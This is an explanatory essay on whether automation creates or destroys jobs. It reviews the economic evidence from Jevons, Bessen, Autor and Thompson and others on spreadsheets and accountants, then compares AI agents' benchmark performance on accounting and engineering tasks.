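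Coal is also a less comforting analogy for labour because an engine always needs some fuel. Jevons noted that an ordinary good steam engine burned about 4 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour, and that a theoretically perfect one working at the usual temperatures would still need 1.86 pounds, or about 46% as much. He thought that engines driven by hot air might eventually need less than a third of the ordinary engine's coal, but in the table above, total use starts to fall only when the input per unit of work is well below that. No law of physics sets a similar minimum for the time an accountant spends on a forecast. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) accordingly applies the paradox to labour only where demand is sensitive to price and the automated tasks still need human skills alongside them.

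The elasticity of substitution measures how readily employers switch from people to machines when machines become cheaper relative to wages. In the standard model with labour and machines as the only inputs, cheaper machines raise employment if the price elasticity of demand for the product is greater than the elasticity of substitution. If employers can switch easily, machines will do most of the extra work even when sales rise a lot.

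Jevons also admitted that the extra demand might not appear in the industry that had become more efficient. He thought this hardly mattered, because progress in one trade stimulates others, which also burn coal. That is a good argument about total coal use or total employment, but a bookkeeping clerk benefits from growth in another industry only if that industry hires bookkeeping clerks.

### Why the response fades

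The examples so far assume that elasticity is the same at every price, which gets less believable as the price falls. Few businesses would want 89 times as many forecasts. The economist James Bessen of Boston University has used three American industries to argue that elasticity usually starts high and declines as the price falls.

In the nineteenth century, the output of cotton cloth per hour of work rose nearly thirtyfold, but mills hired more workers because consumption rose a hundredfold. Later, employment fell even as productivity kept rising. American makers of cotton and synthetic cloth had over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, while the number in steelworks fell from over 500,000 to 100,000. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) tries to explain both the rise and the fall without assuming that people's tastes changed.

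He borrowed an idea that Jules Dupuit published in 1844. People have many uses for a product, and each use is worth a different amount to them. Someone may pay a great deal for a first set of clothes but will buy cloth curtains only if cloth is cheap. People buy the product for every use that is worth more to them than the price.

Suppose the businesses in a town have 100 possible uses for a financial forecast, with values spread evenly between $0 and $1,000. Accountants cost $50 an hour, and the price of a forecast is the cost of their time.

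| Price | Hours per forecast | Forecasts bought | Elasticity | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 16 | 20 | 4.00 | 320 |
| $500 | 10 | 50 | 1.00 | 500 |
| $200 | 4 | 80 | 0.25 | 320 |
| $50 | 1 | 95 | 0.05 | 95 |

At $800, most possible uses are too expensive, so a 10% price cut, to $720, raises sales by 40%, from 20 to 28. At $200, a 10% cut raises sales by only 2.5%, from 80 to 82, because businesses already buy forecasts for nearly everything they could use them for. Employment therefore rises and then falls as productivity improves, even though preferences haven't changed.

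Bessen proved that the same pattern follows from several common distributions of values, including the bell curve. He then fitted the model to two centuries of data and got what he calls very rough estimates of the elasticity at the start and end of each series.

| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
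| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Other economists attribute the decline of manufacturing jobs to rising incomes, since richer households spend a smaller share of their money on necessities such as clothing. Bessen objects that this doesn't explain the earlier boom, and that prices changed far more than incomes did. Between 1810 and 2011, American income per person rose thirtyfold, while output per hour in cotton textiles rose more than eight hundredfold. The booms also began soon after particular inventions, such as the power loom in 1814 and Henry Ford's assembly line in 1913. But incomes do matter for some services. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) points out that people spend a growing share of their money on health care as they get richer, so demand for it can rise even if prices don't fall.

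The model fits the data closely, but a smooth curve with a few adjustable numbers will often fit a series that rises and then levels off. The model also assumes a fixed set of uses, whereas a new use for steel would restart the growth in demand and a new substitute would cut it short. Three manufacturing industries are a narrow basis for judging professional services, and Bessen says there is no guarantee that new technologies will meet similar demand.

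If he is right, fast automation is not in itself a reason to expect job losses. Faster progress adds jobs faster while demand is elastic and people are still needed, and removes them faster once most needs are met. But his model has no delays, so it does not address Lichtenberg's worry that new demand may arrive too late for the people displaced.

Bessen adds that demand no longer affects employment in an occupation once machines do all of its work (a = 0). He considers this rare so far. Of 271 occupations in the 1950 census, he found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But an occupation can lose most of its workers and still appear in the statistics, as telephone operators did, so this count understates how common near-complete automation has been.

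### Which tasks the machine takes

Elasticity helps explain how much work an occupation has, but not why its pay can rise even as it loses jobs. David Autor and Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology offer an explanation based on expertise, the ability to do tasks that need training or specialised knowledge. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two groups of clerks whose routine tasks computers took over.

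| | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Change | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Pay is adjusted for inflation. The 1980 count of bookkeeping clerks is lower than the census total of 1.80 million, probably because the two economists redrew the categories to make them comparable across four decades.

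Their explanation is that software automated the easier parts of the bookkeeping clerk's job, such as recording transactions, and left problems that need more knowledge, so fewer people could do the job. It automated the harder parts of the inventory clerk's job, such as computing prices and checking stock against records, and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could do.

The model behind this ranks skilled tasks from 0, the easiest, to 1, the hardest. A worker with expertise of 0.6 can do every task up to 0.6 and none above it. Each occupation combines skilled tasks, up to some maximum difficulty, with generic tasks such as greeting customers, which anyone can do but machines can't. A worker must be able to do all the occupation's tasks that machines don't do. Automation starts with the easiest skilled tasks and moves on to harder ones.

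If an occupation's hardest task ranks 0.6 and machines can do tasks only up to 0.3, the job still requires expertise of 0.6, but each worker produces more with the machines' help, so pay rises. When machines reach 0.6, only generic tasks are left. People without expertise can then enter, so employment jumps and pay drops to the level of other unskilled work. If automation continues, workers gradually leave for occupations that lost their expert tasks more recently, because those are more productive. MIT Sloan's *A new look at how automation changes the value of labor* quotes Thompson's example of taxi drivers, whose knowledge of local streets lost its value when satellite navigation arrived. Many more people became drivers, and pay fell, though ride-hailing apps also contributed by making it easier to start driving for a living.

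### Measuring expertise from job descriptions

To test this on other occupations, Autor and Thompson measured how much expertise each task requires, assuming that specialists use specialised words. A word scores high if it is rare in general reading and appears mainly in one subject. "Elasticity" scores high because it nearly always comes from economics, whereas "pernicious" is also rare but appears in all kinds of writing. They took word frequencies from a guide based on American school and college texts, and used a list of 3,000 words familiar to nine- and ten-year-olds to correct some misleading scores. A task's score is the average for the words in its description, and an occupation's score is the average for its tasks.

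The descriptions came from two government catalogues of occupations, dated 1977 and 2018. The catalogues word the same task differently, so Autor and Thompson used a language model to turn each description into numbers representing its meaning. They counted a 1977 task as removed if it had no close match in 2018, and a 2018 task as added if it had no close match in 1977. File clerks, for example, lost the task of punching data onto cards and gained the task of typing it into computers. Autor and Thompson then compared these changes with pay and employment in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018.

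Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on the measure paid about 18% more in 1980 and 36% more in 2018. But some of its rankings are odd. Dental assistants score well above computer scientists, and executives score low because their task descriptions, such as "prepare plans", are vague.

When an occupation's expertise score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation in a decade, its pay grew by about 1.8% more than it otherwise would have, and its employment by about 5% less. Both differences are in the direction the model implies. Separately, an occupation whose number of tasks increased by 10% had about 14% more employment and 3% higher pay. These are averages from a statistical comparison. Changes in expertise alone account for only about 2% of the differences in employment growth between occupations, so an occupation's score would be a poor guide to how many people it will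 employ.

The second finding is more useful for understanding what happened to accountants. Spreadsheets removed some of their least expert work. According to the expertise argument, this should have raised their pay and held back their numbers. Yet their numbers grew slightly faster than total employment until 2000. New tasks, such as answering the what-if questions in Goldstein's broadcast, could explain the difference.

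### How far the evidence supports the theory

Bookkeeping clerks' average pay rose by 39% between 1980 and 2018, which only kept up with the pay of women in general. Nearly all the clerks were women in 1980, and Autor and Thompson's figures imply that women's average pay rose by roughly 40% over the same period. The clerks' pay might have been lower without the change in their tasks, but we can't tell that from the comparison with inventory clerks. The average may also have risen partly because the lowest-paid clerks left. Autor and Thompson tried to separate changes in who held a job from changes in what it paid, but their data were not precise enough.

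Some of the growth in inventory clerks may have come from the expansion of large shops and warehouses over these decades. Some may also come from relabelling, because later official categories grouped stock clerks with people who stock shelves and fill orders.

The model alone does not easily explain the fall in the number of bookkeeping clerks. In its formal version, an occupation that keeps its hardest tasks also keeps all its workers, because removing easy tasks does not disqualify anyone who could already do the hard ones. Its employment falls only relative to occupations that unskilled workers are entering. Something else must have cut the number of clerks by half a million. Autor and Thompson accept in a footnote that saturated demand is a plausible alternative explanation, but they rule it out in the model by assuming that demand for every occupation's output has an elasticity above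 1. Bessen found that this condition had failed in mature industries.

Autor and Thompson also tried to get closer to cause and effect. They calculated how each occupation's score would have changed if it had lost all of its 1977 routine tasks, meaning those that follow explicit rules, and used this to predict later changes in pay and employment. The prediction worked well for pay. The estimated effect on employment was close to zero until they left out four occupations with extreme losses, after which it became strong and statistically clear. The four were telephone operators, some office-machine operators, lathe operators and textile-machine operators. Autor and Thompson had already excluded typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because all of their tasks counted as routine, leaving none to score.

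Imports hurt some of the factory occupations, so there are reasons to treat them separately. But if an analysis leaves out jobs in which machines took over nearly all the work, we can't learn much from it about that outcome. The employment result applies to occupations that kept a substantial core of human work, which are on the left-hand side of the peak in the earlier example. Autor and Thompson describe their evidence as "illustrative rather than definitive".

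### When employers redraw the job

Autor and Thompson also assume that employers can't split up an occupation's tasks. In practice, employers can give the tasks that remain after automation to someone else. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, models how they decide. Giving simple tasks to an expert wastes expensive time, but when several people share the work, each has to reconstruct what the last one did. Automation makes a job easier to split if the machine produces results in a standard form that anyone can pick up, but if operating the machine requires knowledge of the case, the person who has that knowledge may take on more of the work.

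In Gans's model, keeping tasks together may also preserve a senior job while the job of the junior worker who used to do the automated task disappears. Bookkeeping fits this well. An accountant with a ledger program can deal with a client's disputed invoice while preparing the accounts, and no longer needs a clerk to post the other invoices.

Automating part of a job can improve the service as well as make it cheaper. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) considers work in which a mistake in any one task spoils the whole. Suppose a service has two steps and a worker gets each right 90% of the time, so 81% of results are good. If a machine does one step with 99% accuracy, and the worker uses the time saved to raise the other to 95%, then 94% of results are good. Customers may pay more for that, or buy more of it at the same price. The worker's remaining task becomes more valuable because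 the whole result depends on it, and total pay can rise even as the machine takes over more. That rise could mean higher wages for the same number of people, or for fewer, so it is not by itself a reason to expect more jobs.

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* applies these ideas to Amodei's picture of people doing the last tenth of a job. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents might spend the time on strategy and attract more clients, or the firm might have the same clients and need fewer lawyers. To predict which will happen, Gans would want to know which tasks remain, who can do them, whether firms will combine or split them, and how many more clients a cheaper or better service would bring in. An estimate of the share of tasks a machine can do doesn't provide any of this information.

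## Did the tools cause the growth, or would it have happened anyway?

The spreadsheet may have created some accounting jobs, but most of the growth in the number of accountants after 1980 would have happened even if the profession had only kept pace with the workforce. Economists who compared many occupations, places or industries found that computers tended to help some office workers at the expense of others. None of their comparisons isolates the spreadsheet's effect in the 1980s, when its use was spreading.

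### What else could have added accountants

The number of accountants rose by about 600,000 between 1980 and 2010. If accountants had only kept their 1980 share of all workers, it would still have risen by about 460,000. That leaves about 140,000 to be explained by the spreadsheet, new laws, the growth of finance and everything else. That difference doesn't measure the spreadsheet's effect, because an occupation doesn't keep its share automatically. Bookkeeping clerks lost more than half of theirs over the same period, and accountants might have lost share too if nobody had asked them new what-if questions. But it would be wrong to credit the spreadsheet with all 600,000.

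Evans credits new regulation with some of the growth, and the timing fits best in the 1970s, when the number of accountants grew much faster than it did after spreadsheets arrived. A 1974 pension law required annual audits of larger company pension plans, and the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 required listed companies to keep accurate books and proper accounting controls. The modern income tax, which Congress introduced in 1913, may have had a similar effect, since the census count of accountants rose fivefold between 1900 and 1920.

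The Sarbanes-Oxley Act is a much weaker explanation, because Congress passed it in 2002, too late to explain any of the growth in the 1980s and 1990s. The law followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It made managers of listed companies assess their own financial controls and made auditors check the assessment, starting with the larger companies in late 2004. The number of accountants grew only half as fast as the labour force after 2000, according to Baksy (2024) in *Technology Adoption and the Slowdown in Skilled Labor Demand*, so the law did not set off a hiring boom, though it may have prevented a fall.

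Finance does not explain much of the growth either. Jobs in finance, insurance and real estate rose by about half between 1980 and 2010, only slightly faster than American jobs overall. Most accountants worked in other industries. Finance did take a much larger share of national income over that period, and more complicated financial contracts may have made extra work for accountants at companies outside finance. But finance's share kept growing until about 2007, several years after growth in the number of accountants had slowed.

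A larger supply of graduates is a good explanation for the growth in accounting jobs in the 1970s, when the pay advantage of American graduates shrank and women took two-thirds of the new jobs. It does not fit the 1990s, when the number of graduate accountants rose and their average pay also rose, by 8.5% after inflation according to Baksy, so employers must have wanted more of them. But this isn't evidence that spreadsheets raised demand, because graduates' pay in general had been rising relative to other workers' pay since 1980.

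The last rival explanation is that employers upgraded clerks' jobs and called the people in them accountants. This cannot explain the 1970s, when the number of clerks rose by about 320,000 and the number of accountants by about 340,000. It could explain much of the growth in accountants after 1980, when the number of clerks fell by about as much as the number of accountants rose. Dillender and Forsythe (2022), in *Computerization of White Collar Jobs*, found clear signs of such upgrading in more than eight million online job advertisements from 2007 and from 2010–2016. When a firm began asking for new software skills in an office support job, it also asked for more qualifications and added tasks from finance, accounting, law and management. These advertisements appeared long after the spreadsheet arrived, and they don't show how many upgraded clerks got a new title. Still, the changes in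 them make it risky to treat "clerk" and "accountant" as fixed kinds of work.

### Did expensive accountants sell the software?

VisiCalc went on sale to a fast-growing profession whose time was expensive, so demand for accountants may have helped create demand for spreadsheets, as well as the reverse. Bessen (2016) points out in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* that a firm gains more by automating an accountant's work than a file clerk's, because the accountant's time costs more. He found that pay, the size of an occupation and the need for a degree predicted computer use much better than the amount of routine work did.

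Baksy tested this idea on accounting software. He divided the United States into commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work, and measured the share of workplaces in each zone that had adopted the software. In zones where graduate accountants' pay was 10% higher than in other zones of the same state, that share rose about 1.6 percentage points more over the next ten years.

High pay and heavy software use might both result from something else, such as a local concentration of banks. Baksy therefore looked for a change that made accountants scarcer for reasons unrelated to software. Between 1983, when Florida went first, and 2015, when Colorado went last, American states adopted a rule requiring certified public accountants to complete 150 hours of college credit instead of 120, roughly an extra year of study. Baksy cites earlier research which found that the rule cut the number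 of first-time candidates for the accountancy exam by up to 15%.

Using the rule to predict pay, he again found that higher pay for accountants led to more software. The direction of this effect is more credible than its size. The estimate was about ten times as large as his earlier one, which is hard to believe, and he warns that the rule predicts pay too weakly for the exact figure to mean much.

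Baksy then found that accountants' pay grew more slowly between 1990 and 2010 where the software spread faster. Pay growth was about 4.4 percentage points lower per decade in zones at the 75th percentile of adoption than in zones at the 25th. This is what one would expect if firms bought the software to avoid hiring expensive people. But pay that is unusually high in one decade often falls back towards the average in the next, which could explain part of the pattern. Baksy also counted a workplace as an adopter whether one person or fifty used the program.

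If he is right, a simple comparison would overstate how much software helped accountants. Places and firms with strong demand for accountants would buy more software, so the two would be found together even if software had not raised that demand.

### Do occupations that use computers grow faster?

Bessen's study is the strongest statistical support for the optimists. He followed 317 American occupations from 1980 to 2013 and compared their growth with the share of their workers who reported using a computer at work in a government survey. Occupations with more computer users grew faster, even among jobs with a lot of routine work. Maksymov made a similar but rougher comparison using major occupational groups.

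But occupations also grew more slowly when other people in their industry used computers. In publishing, Bessen's example, designers used to send a sketch to typesetters, mark up the result and send it back. Desktop publishing software let designers set the page themselves, so publishers hired more designers and fewer typesetters.

The net effect on jobs depends on which of these effects is larger, and Bessen's estimate changed with his method. In the first version of his paper, from November 2015, he estimated a slightly negative net effect.

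| Version | Extra growth per year from an occupation's own computer use | Net effect per year, after losses to computer users in other occupations |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | 0.9% | −0.07% |
| May 2016, without allowing for work moved abroad | 1.06% | Too close to zero to tell |
| May 2016, allowing for work moved abroad | 1.7% | 0.45% |

Over 33 years, a gain of 0.45% a year adds up to about 16% more jobs, and a loss of 0.07% a year to about 2% fewer. When Bessen also allowed for differences between broad industries, his estimates fell back close to those in the middle row, so the 0.45% is the most favourable of several reasonable estimates. It also does not show the large shift of jobs between pay groups. In the best-paid quarter of occupations, where 70% of people used computers, computer use went with faster job growth. In the worst-paid quarter, where only 17% did, the net effect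 was a loss of 0.43% a year.

Bessen says his result "is not causal". He tested the claim that computers were destroying jobs overall, reasoning that if this were true, the occupations that used them should have been shrinking whatever else was going on. Those occupations grew instead, which is useful evidence against the gloomiest forecasts but does not show that computers caused the growth. Well-paid office occupations could have been expanding because the country had more graduates and fewer factories, and employers could have bought computers for them for the reasons Baksy gives.

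Bessen tried to deal with this by using the time people spend sitting at work to predict their computer use. He argues that sitting is linked to job growth only through computer use. That is doubtful, since seated jobs are mostly office jobs, and the economy was moving towards office work anyway. He also reports in a footnote that occupations in which computer use rose faster did not grow significantly faster. Bessen takes this to mean that existing users keep benefiting from better software. That is possible, but one would also expect this result if computers had gone to occupations that were growing for other reasons.

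### Two centuries of patents

Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, measured how closely workers' tasks resembled new inventions, rather than who used the machines. They used a language model to list the tasks of every census occupation in each decade from 1850 to 2010, and a program to compare the wording of those tasks with that of new patents. An occupation's exposure was high if many of its tasks closely matched new patents.

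Occupations whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between occupations, grew by 11 to 13 percentage points less over a decade. For the same average exposure, occupations grew by 6 to 7 points more if that exposure was more concentrated in a few tasks, again by a typical difference. Liu and colleagues explain that people can shift their time to the tasks machines don't do, as accountants could when spreadsheets took over the adding up.

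These results are compatible with Bessen's. In his data, an accountant who uses a ledger program to do the posting a clerk once did counts as a computer user. The clerk who lost that work isn't counted, even though the program resembled her tasks. Bessen's measure therefore tends to capture people who kept the work, while a task-based measure also includes those who lost it.

They found that from 1910 to 1970, occupations whose cognitive tasks matched new patents grew faster than others. One patent from those years, for a calculating machine, matched the accountant's task of preparing financial statements from ledgers. From 1960 to 2020, occupations with exposed cognitive tasks grew more slowly. On this evidence, the optimists have a better case for the mechanical calculator than for the spreadsheet, which arrived in the later period, when office technology had begun to replace mental work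 on average. Accountants could still have been an exception.

To get closer to cause and effect, Liu and colleagues predicted each decade's inventions from earlier breakthroughs in related fields. For example, advances in data storage led to advances in computing in the 1980s and 1990s. The results hardly changed, so inventors probably hadn't just aimed at occupations that were already declining. But the measures of exposure and concentration together account for only about 2% of the differences in growth between occupations. In every period they studied, technology also explains less than half of the gap in growth between the most and least educated occupations. The rest must come from other factors, including more schooling and changing demand.

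Christina Patterson, an economist who commented on the paper, doubted its explanation of why concentrated exposure did less harm. The language model produced 10 to 15 tasks for almost every job, even simple ones. When she tried it on a 1920s telephone operator, it listed twelve, including plugging in cords, watching lights and ringing subscribers. Most were parts of a single task, connecting calls. An automatic exchange would therefore seem to affect many tasks when it had really abolished one essential task. Occupations with concentrated exposure might have done better because the machine took over something minor, not because people moved to other work. Lawrence Schmidt, who co-wrote the paper, replied that splitting an important task into many pieces gives it more weight, which is partly what one would want.

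Patterson's reading fits the spreadsheet quite well. Recalculating a budget could take an accountant all day, but clients were paying for the budget and the advice. If an invention had automated the advice instead of the arithmetic, accountants could not have kept their jobs by doing more arithmetic.

The study also found that, without the adjustment for concentration, a typical amount of extra exposure reduced the number of 46-to-65-year-olds who stayed in an occupation over the next decade by about 11%, but made little difference to those aged 16 to 25. Some of the older workers may have chosen to retire early, but the finding is a reason not to assume that bookkeeping shrank painlessly, with employers simply not replacing people who left.

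### Office software and accounting degrees

Studies of particular places and industries give more direct evidence about spreadsheets. In advertisements for office support jobs, Dillender and Forsythe most often found ordinary office software such as Microsoft Word and Excel. These jobs include secretaries, financial clerks and bookkeeping clerks, but not accountants. The economists used national trends and each area's older mix of jobs to predict how much new software the area would adopt, so that a local boom would not distort the comparison.

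Where software adoption was one standard deviation higher, employment in office support was about 1 percentage point lower, but total employment was about 1 point higher as a share of the population. College-educated women got all of the additional jobs. Pay rose by more than 3% for office support workers with degrees, while people without degrees in other occupations earned about 4% less. These results give some support to both optimistic and pessimistic views of the software's effect on jobs.

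The method works only if areas with many office jobs did not also differ from the rest in ways that affected employment. That is a strong assumption for a period that includes the 2008–2009 recession, because cities recovered from it at very different speeds. Dillender and Forsythe got broadly similar results when they left out the largest cities, which is some reassurance.

*Technological Investment and Accounting* (Friedman, Sutherland and Vetter, 2024) compared industries between 2009 and 2019. It found that when an industry raised its software spending by 11%, a typical annual increase, it employed 2.4% more people with finance degrees and 1.7% more with other business degrees, but only 0.8% more with accounting degrees.

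Pay data suggest that weak demand, not just a shortage of accounting graduates, was part of the reason. Finance graduates' pay rose with software spending, while accounting graduates' pay stayed flat or fell slightly. The gap between the two groups' median earnings grew from about $5,000 in 2009 to $17,000 in 2021. Among accounting graduates, the few who had also studied a technical subject did better, and the oldest did worse.

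Growing industries buy more software and hire more people, so software may have caused little of the growth in all three groups. The differences between the groups are better evidence of software's effect, since all three worked in the same industries. But people's degrees don't always match their occupations. Someone who studied accounting may now run a factory, and many people in finance departments do work that a census official would classify as accounting.

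In October, Rotterdam School of Management (2026) announced in *From ledgers to Lotus* that Caspar David Peter had received funding to study how the original spreadsheet affected accountants' pay. The announcement included no results.

### Were the favourable cases picked because they ended well?

People who argue from history usually choose accountants or bank tellers as their examples, and rarely typists. In the 2015 version of his paper, Bessen listed tellers, shop cashiers, paralegals and sales workers as occupations that had grown despite automation, and suggested that tellers might be "more a representative example than an exception". These occupations have had a mixed record since then, and some of the jobs that people now cite as lost to automation also grew for a while alongside the machines.

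| Occupation | New technology | Early record | Later record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | Automatic exchanges | More operators in 1950 than in 1920 | A few thousand left |
| Typists | Word processors | About a million in 1980 | About 50,000 by 2019 |
| Bank tellers | Cash machines | Up 2.0% a year, 2000–2013 | About 600,000 in 2008, 360,000 in 2022 |
| Sales workers | Online shopping | Up 0.4% a year, 2000–2013 | Retail sales jobs down 25% in a decade |
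| Paralegals | Document-search software | Up 1.1% a year, 2000–2013 | Still growing in 2022 |

Telephone operators are the most instructive case. AT&T began replacing manual switchboards around 1920 and had converted more than half of its network by 1940. Operators lost their jobs quickly where an automatic exchange opened. But Americans were making so many more calls, including long-distance calls that still needed an operator, that the country had more operators in 1950 than in 1920. An optimist in 1950 could have said almost exactly the same thing about operators that Klein says about accountants. Patterson, drawing on research by James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross, notes that some older operators moved into clerical or service jobs and others stopped working, while many younger women never entered the occupation.

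Typing, by contrast, has almost disappeared as an occupation, even though people type more than ever. Word processing let one typist produce far more, and it also made typing easy enough for managers to do themselves. Growing demand for typed documents didn't protect typists once other people could do the work.

Bessen gives the usual explanation for the growth in bank teller jobs. Cash machines reduced the number of tellers a branch needed, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them. Tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling services. This is plausible, but Congress also made it much easier in 1994 for banks to open branches in other states, just before the boom in branches. Bank employment had shrunk during the 1990s, after a crisis among savings banks, so growth looks stronger when measured from 2000 than from an earlier peak.

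Then customers began to pay bills and deposit cheques by phone, and banks closed branches. The cash machine had taken over one of the teller's tasks, but the phone removed much of the reason to visit a teller. Bessen's data ended in 2013, when this had barely begun to affect his figures, so people who still cite tellers as a reassuring example have less reason than he did to overlook it.

His example of sales workers has also held up poorly. Their numbers were already growing more slowly than the workforce in 2015, and Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) later reported that employment in retail sales, which is only part of sales, had fallen by a quarter in ten years, probably because of online shopping. Paralegals are a better example for the optimists, since paralegal employment rose from about 280,000 to about 350,000 in the ten years to 2022.

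A pessimist could pick cases just as selectively, and five occupations are too few to show how common each outcome is. Bessen's sample of 317 occupations is better, but he had to leave out 24 that did not appear in every census, and occupations that machines wiped out are especially likely to be among them. Those 24 employed less than 3% of workers, so leaving them out probably didn't change his averages much.

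It is fairer to choose a whole group of jobs as it stood before the technology arrived and track what happened to it. Office support grew from less than 12% of American employment in 1950 to about 17% in 1980, then fell back to its 1950s share by 2019 as personal computers spread, according to NBER's *Computerization's Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022). The number of these jobs did not collapse, because the workforce had grown by more than half since 1980. But their share of employment fell by about five percentage points, while the share of accountants, the optimists' favourite example, rose by about a tenth of a point between 1980 and 2010.

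## How does AI differ from a calculator or a spreadsheet?

A calculator or a spreadsheet did part of an accountant's or engineer's work, but a person still chose what to calculate and decided what the answer meant. An AI agent, an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks with many steps by itself, can often do much of that person's work too. It can find the figures, choose a method, run the spreadsheet and write the report. But it makes mistakes that a calculator never would, so someone usually has to check its work. The amount of checking agents need probably matters more for jobs than the number of tasks they can attempt.

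### One month-end close with three tools

At the end of each month, a company's accountants "close" its books, which means making sure every transaction is in the right month and account before they report the results. Suppose the bakery from the earlier example is closing its December books. The electricity bill won't arrive until January, so someone has to estimate the cost of December's electricity and record it now, in an entry called an accrual.

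*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on this kind of work. Accounting experts wrote 160 tasks set in ten invented companies. Each task had about 14 pass-or-fail criteria. An agent got a short request and had to find the seven or eight files it needed, using accounting software, spreadsheets and code. The table shows the percentage of criteria that the best model met in July 2026.

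| Step in the close | Calculator | Spreadsheet | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record invoices and payments | Adds up an invoice | Stores what someone types in | Reads the documents and posts the entries (58.6%) |
| Match the ledger to the bank statement | Totals each one | Flags differences, once someone has written the formulas | Finds differences and proposes corrections (59.4%) |
| Estimate costs not yet billed | Does the sum | Repeats last month's method | Looks for evidence and chooses a method (51.0%) |
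| Compare results with the budget | Subtracts | Calculates every difference | Also drafts the explanation (57.2%) |
| Ask the owner about a doubtful item | No | No | Can draft the question (not tested) |
| Take responsibility for the accounts | No | No | No |

These scores probably understate how well agents do ordinary bookkeeping, because the test's creators kept tasks on which three earlier models had done badly. They are also out of date. The best overall score rose from 56.4% in July to 71.5% by late November, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. (Mercor, which recruits professionals to test and train AI models, runs the test. It had 100 tasks by then, so the two scores are not strictly comparable.)

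In one practice task, a law firm had wrongly recorded $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers as an ordinary expense rather than as money advanced on a client's behalf. An AI agent saw that two sets of records both showed a zero balance for such advances, concluded that they agreed, and missed the error. It had never opened the document that explained how to treat the fees. A spreadsheet would also have confirmed that the balances matched, but the firm would have expected its accountant to ask why they were zero. Benchek and colleagues examined 74 failures by the three best models and found that none came from misusing the software. Nearly three-quarters were reasoning errors, often about the right documents.

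Engineers have long used finite element programs, which divide a structure into small pieces and calculate the forces in each. Before the program can run, an engineer has to enter the position of every joint, the members that connect the joints, and the supports, materials and loads (*Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems*, 2026). AI agents can now do this setup for simple structures. In *Automating Structural Analysis Across Multiple Software Platforms Using Large Language Models* (2026), agents were more than 90% accurate on each of 20 building-frame problems over ten trials. But a realistic model can take hundreds or thousands of steps to build, according to *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2026).

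Agents do less well on whole engineering jobs. Han, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *PLE*, gave them 85 realistic assignments, such as sizing the cables for a building or laying out a campus around protected wetlands, with an average of 61 project files each. The best agent scored 50.6% overall, 69.9% in civil engineering and 46.6% in structural engineering. On the design tasks it met 91% of the requirements on average, but only 41% of the items it produced met every requirement for safety and feasibility. A design that fails one safety rule isn't nearly finished, because fixing the fault may mean changing everything else.

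The AI company OpenAI has figures on its own staff's work, which is closer to software engineering. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, September 2026) reports that on tasks of four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes still needed a person to step in.

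### Work that nobody can write rules for

Autor and Thompson argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that every machine that automated a task took over something only people had done, so this doesn't make AI different, though people often say it does. A pocket calculator, for example, is far better than any person at arithmetic. They also argue that earlier machines took over skilled work as well as simple work. Factories wiped out the trade of skilled handloom weavers soon after 1815.

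They think AI differs from earlier software because it learns from examples. A conventional program follows rules written by a programmer, so programmers could automate only tasks they could explain completely. That excluded many tasks, because people often know how to do something without being able to explain how. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox, after Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell".

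In bookkeeping, for example, a programmer can write a rule that puts any bill containing the word "electricity" under power costs. The rule fails when the bakery's landlord sends a single bill for rent, power and a repair, which a clerk could sort out at a glance. According to *AccountAgent* (2026), earlier accounting software struggled with complicated documents like this and left people a lot of matching to do by hand. A language model can often split the landlord's bill correctly without anyone writing a rule, because it was trained on so many bills and descriptions of bills.

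This weakens one of the main reasons to expect accountants to benefit from AI as much as they did from the spreadsheet. Ledger programs and spreadsheets took over tasks with clear rules and left the rest to people. AI can attempt both kinds of task. It can also use the older tools, as in the accounting test, where the agents had spreadsheets and could write code. An agent therefore competes more with the person using the spreadsheet than with the spreadsheet itself.

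But rules are easier to check than what a model learns from examples. An accountant who has to defend a figure to a tax inspector needs to know where it came from. If the figure is in a spreadsheet, anyone can click on the cell and read the formula. A language model can produce a description of how it reached an answer, but it usually can't produce the rule it actually followed, a problem Autor has called "Polanyi's revenge".

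### Who checks the answer?

A calculator gives the right answer whenever someone enters the right numbers. A spreadsheet can contain a wrong formula, but once someone corrects it, the formula will work every month. An AI agent may do a task correctly one day and get the same task wrong the next. In the July accounting test, each model tried every task eight times. No model got more than 21.5% of tasks completely right at least once, or more than 2.6% completely right all eight times.

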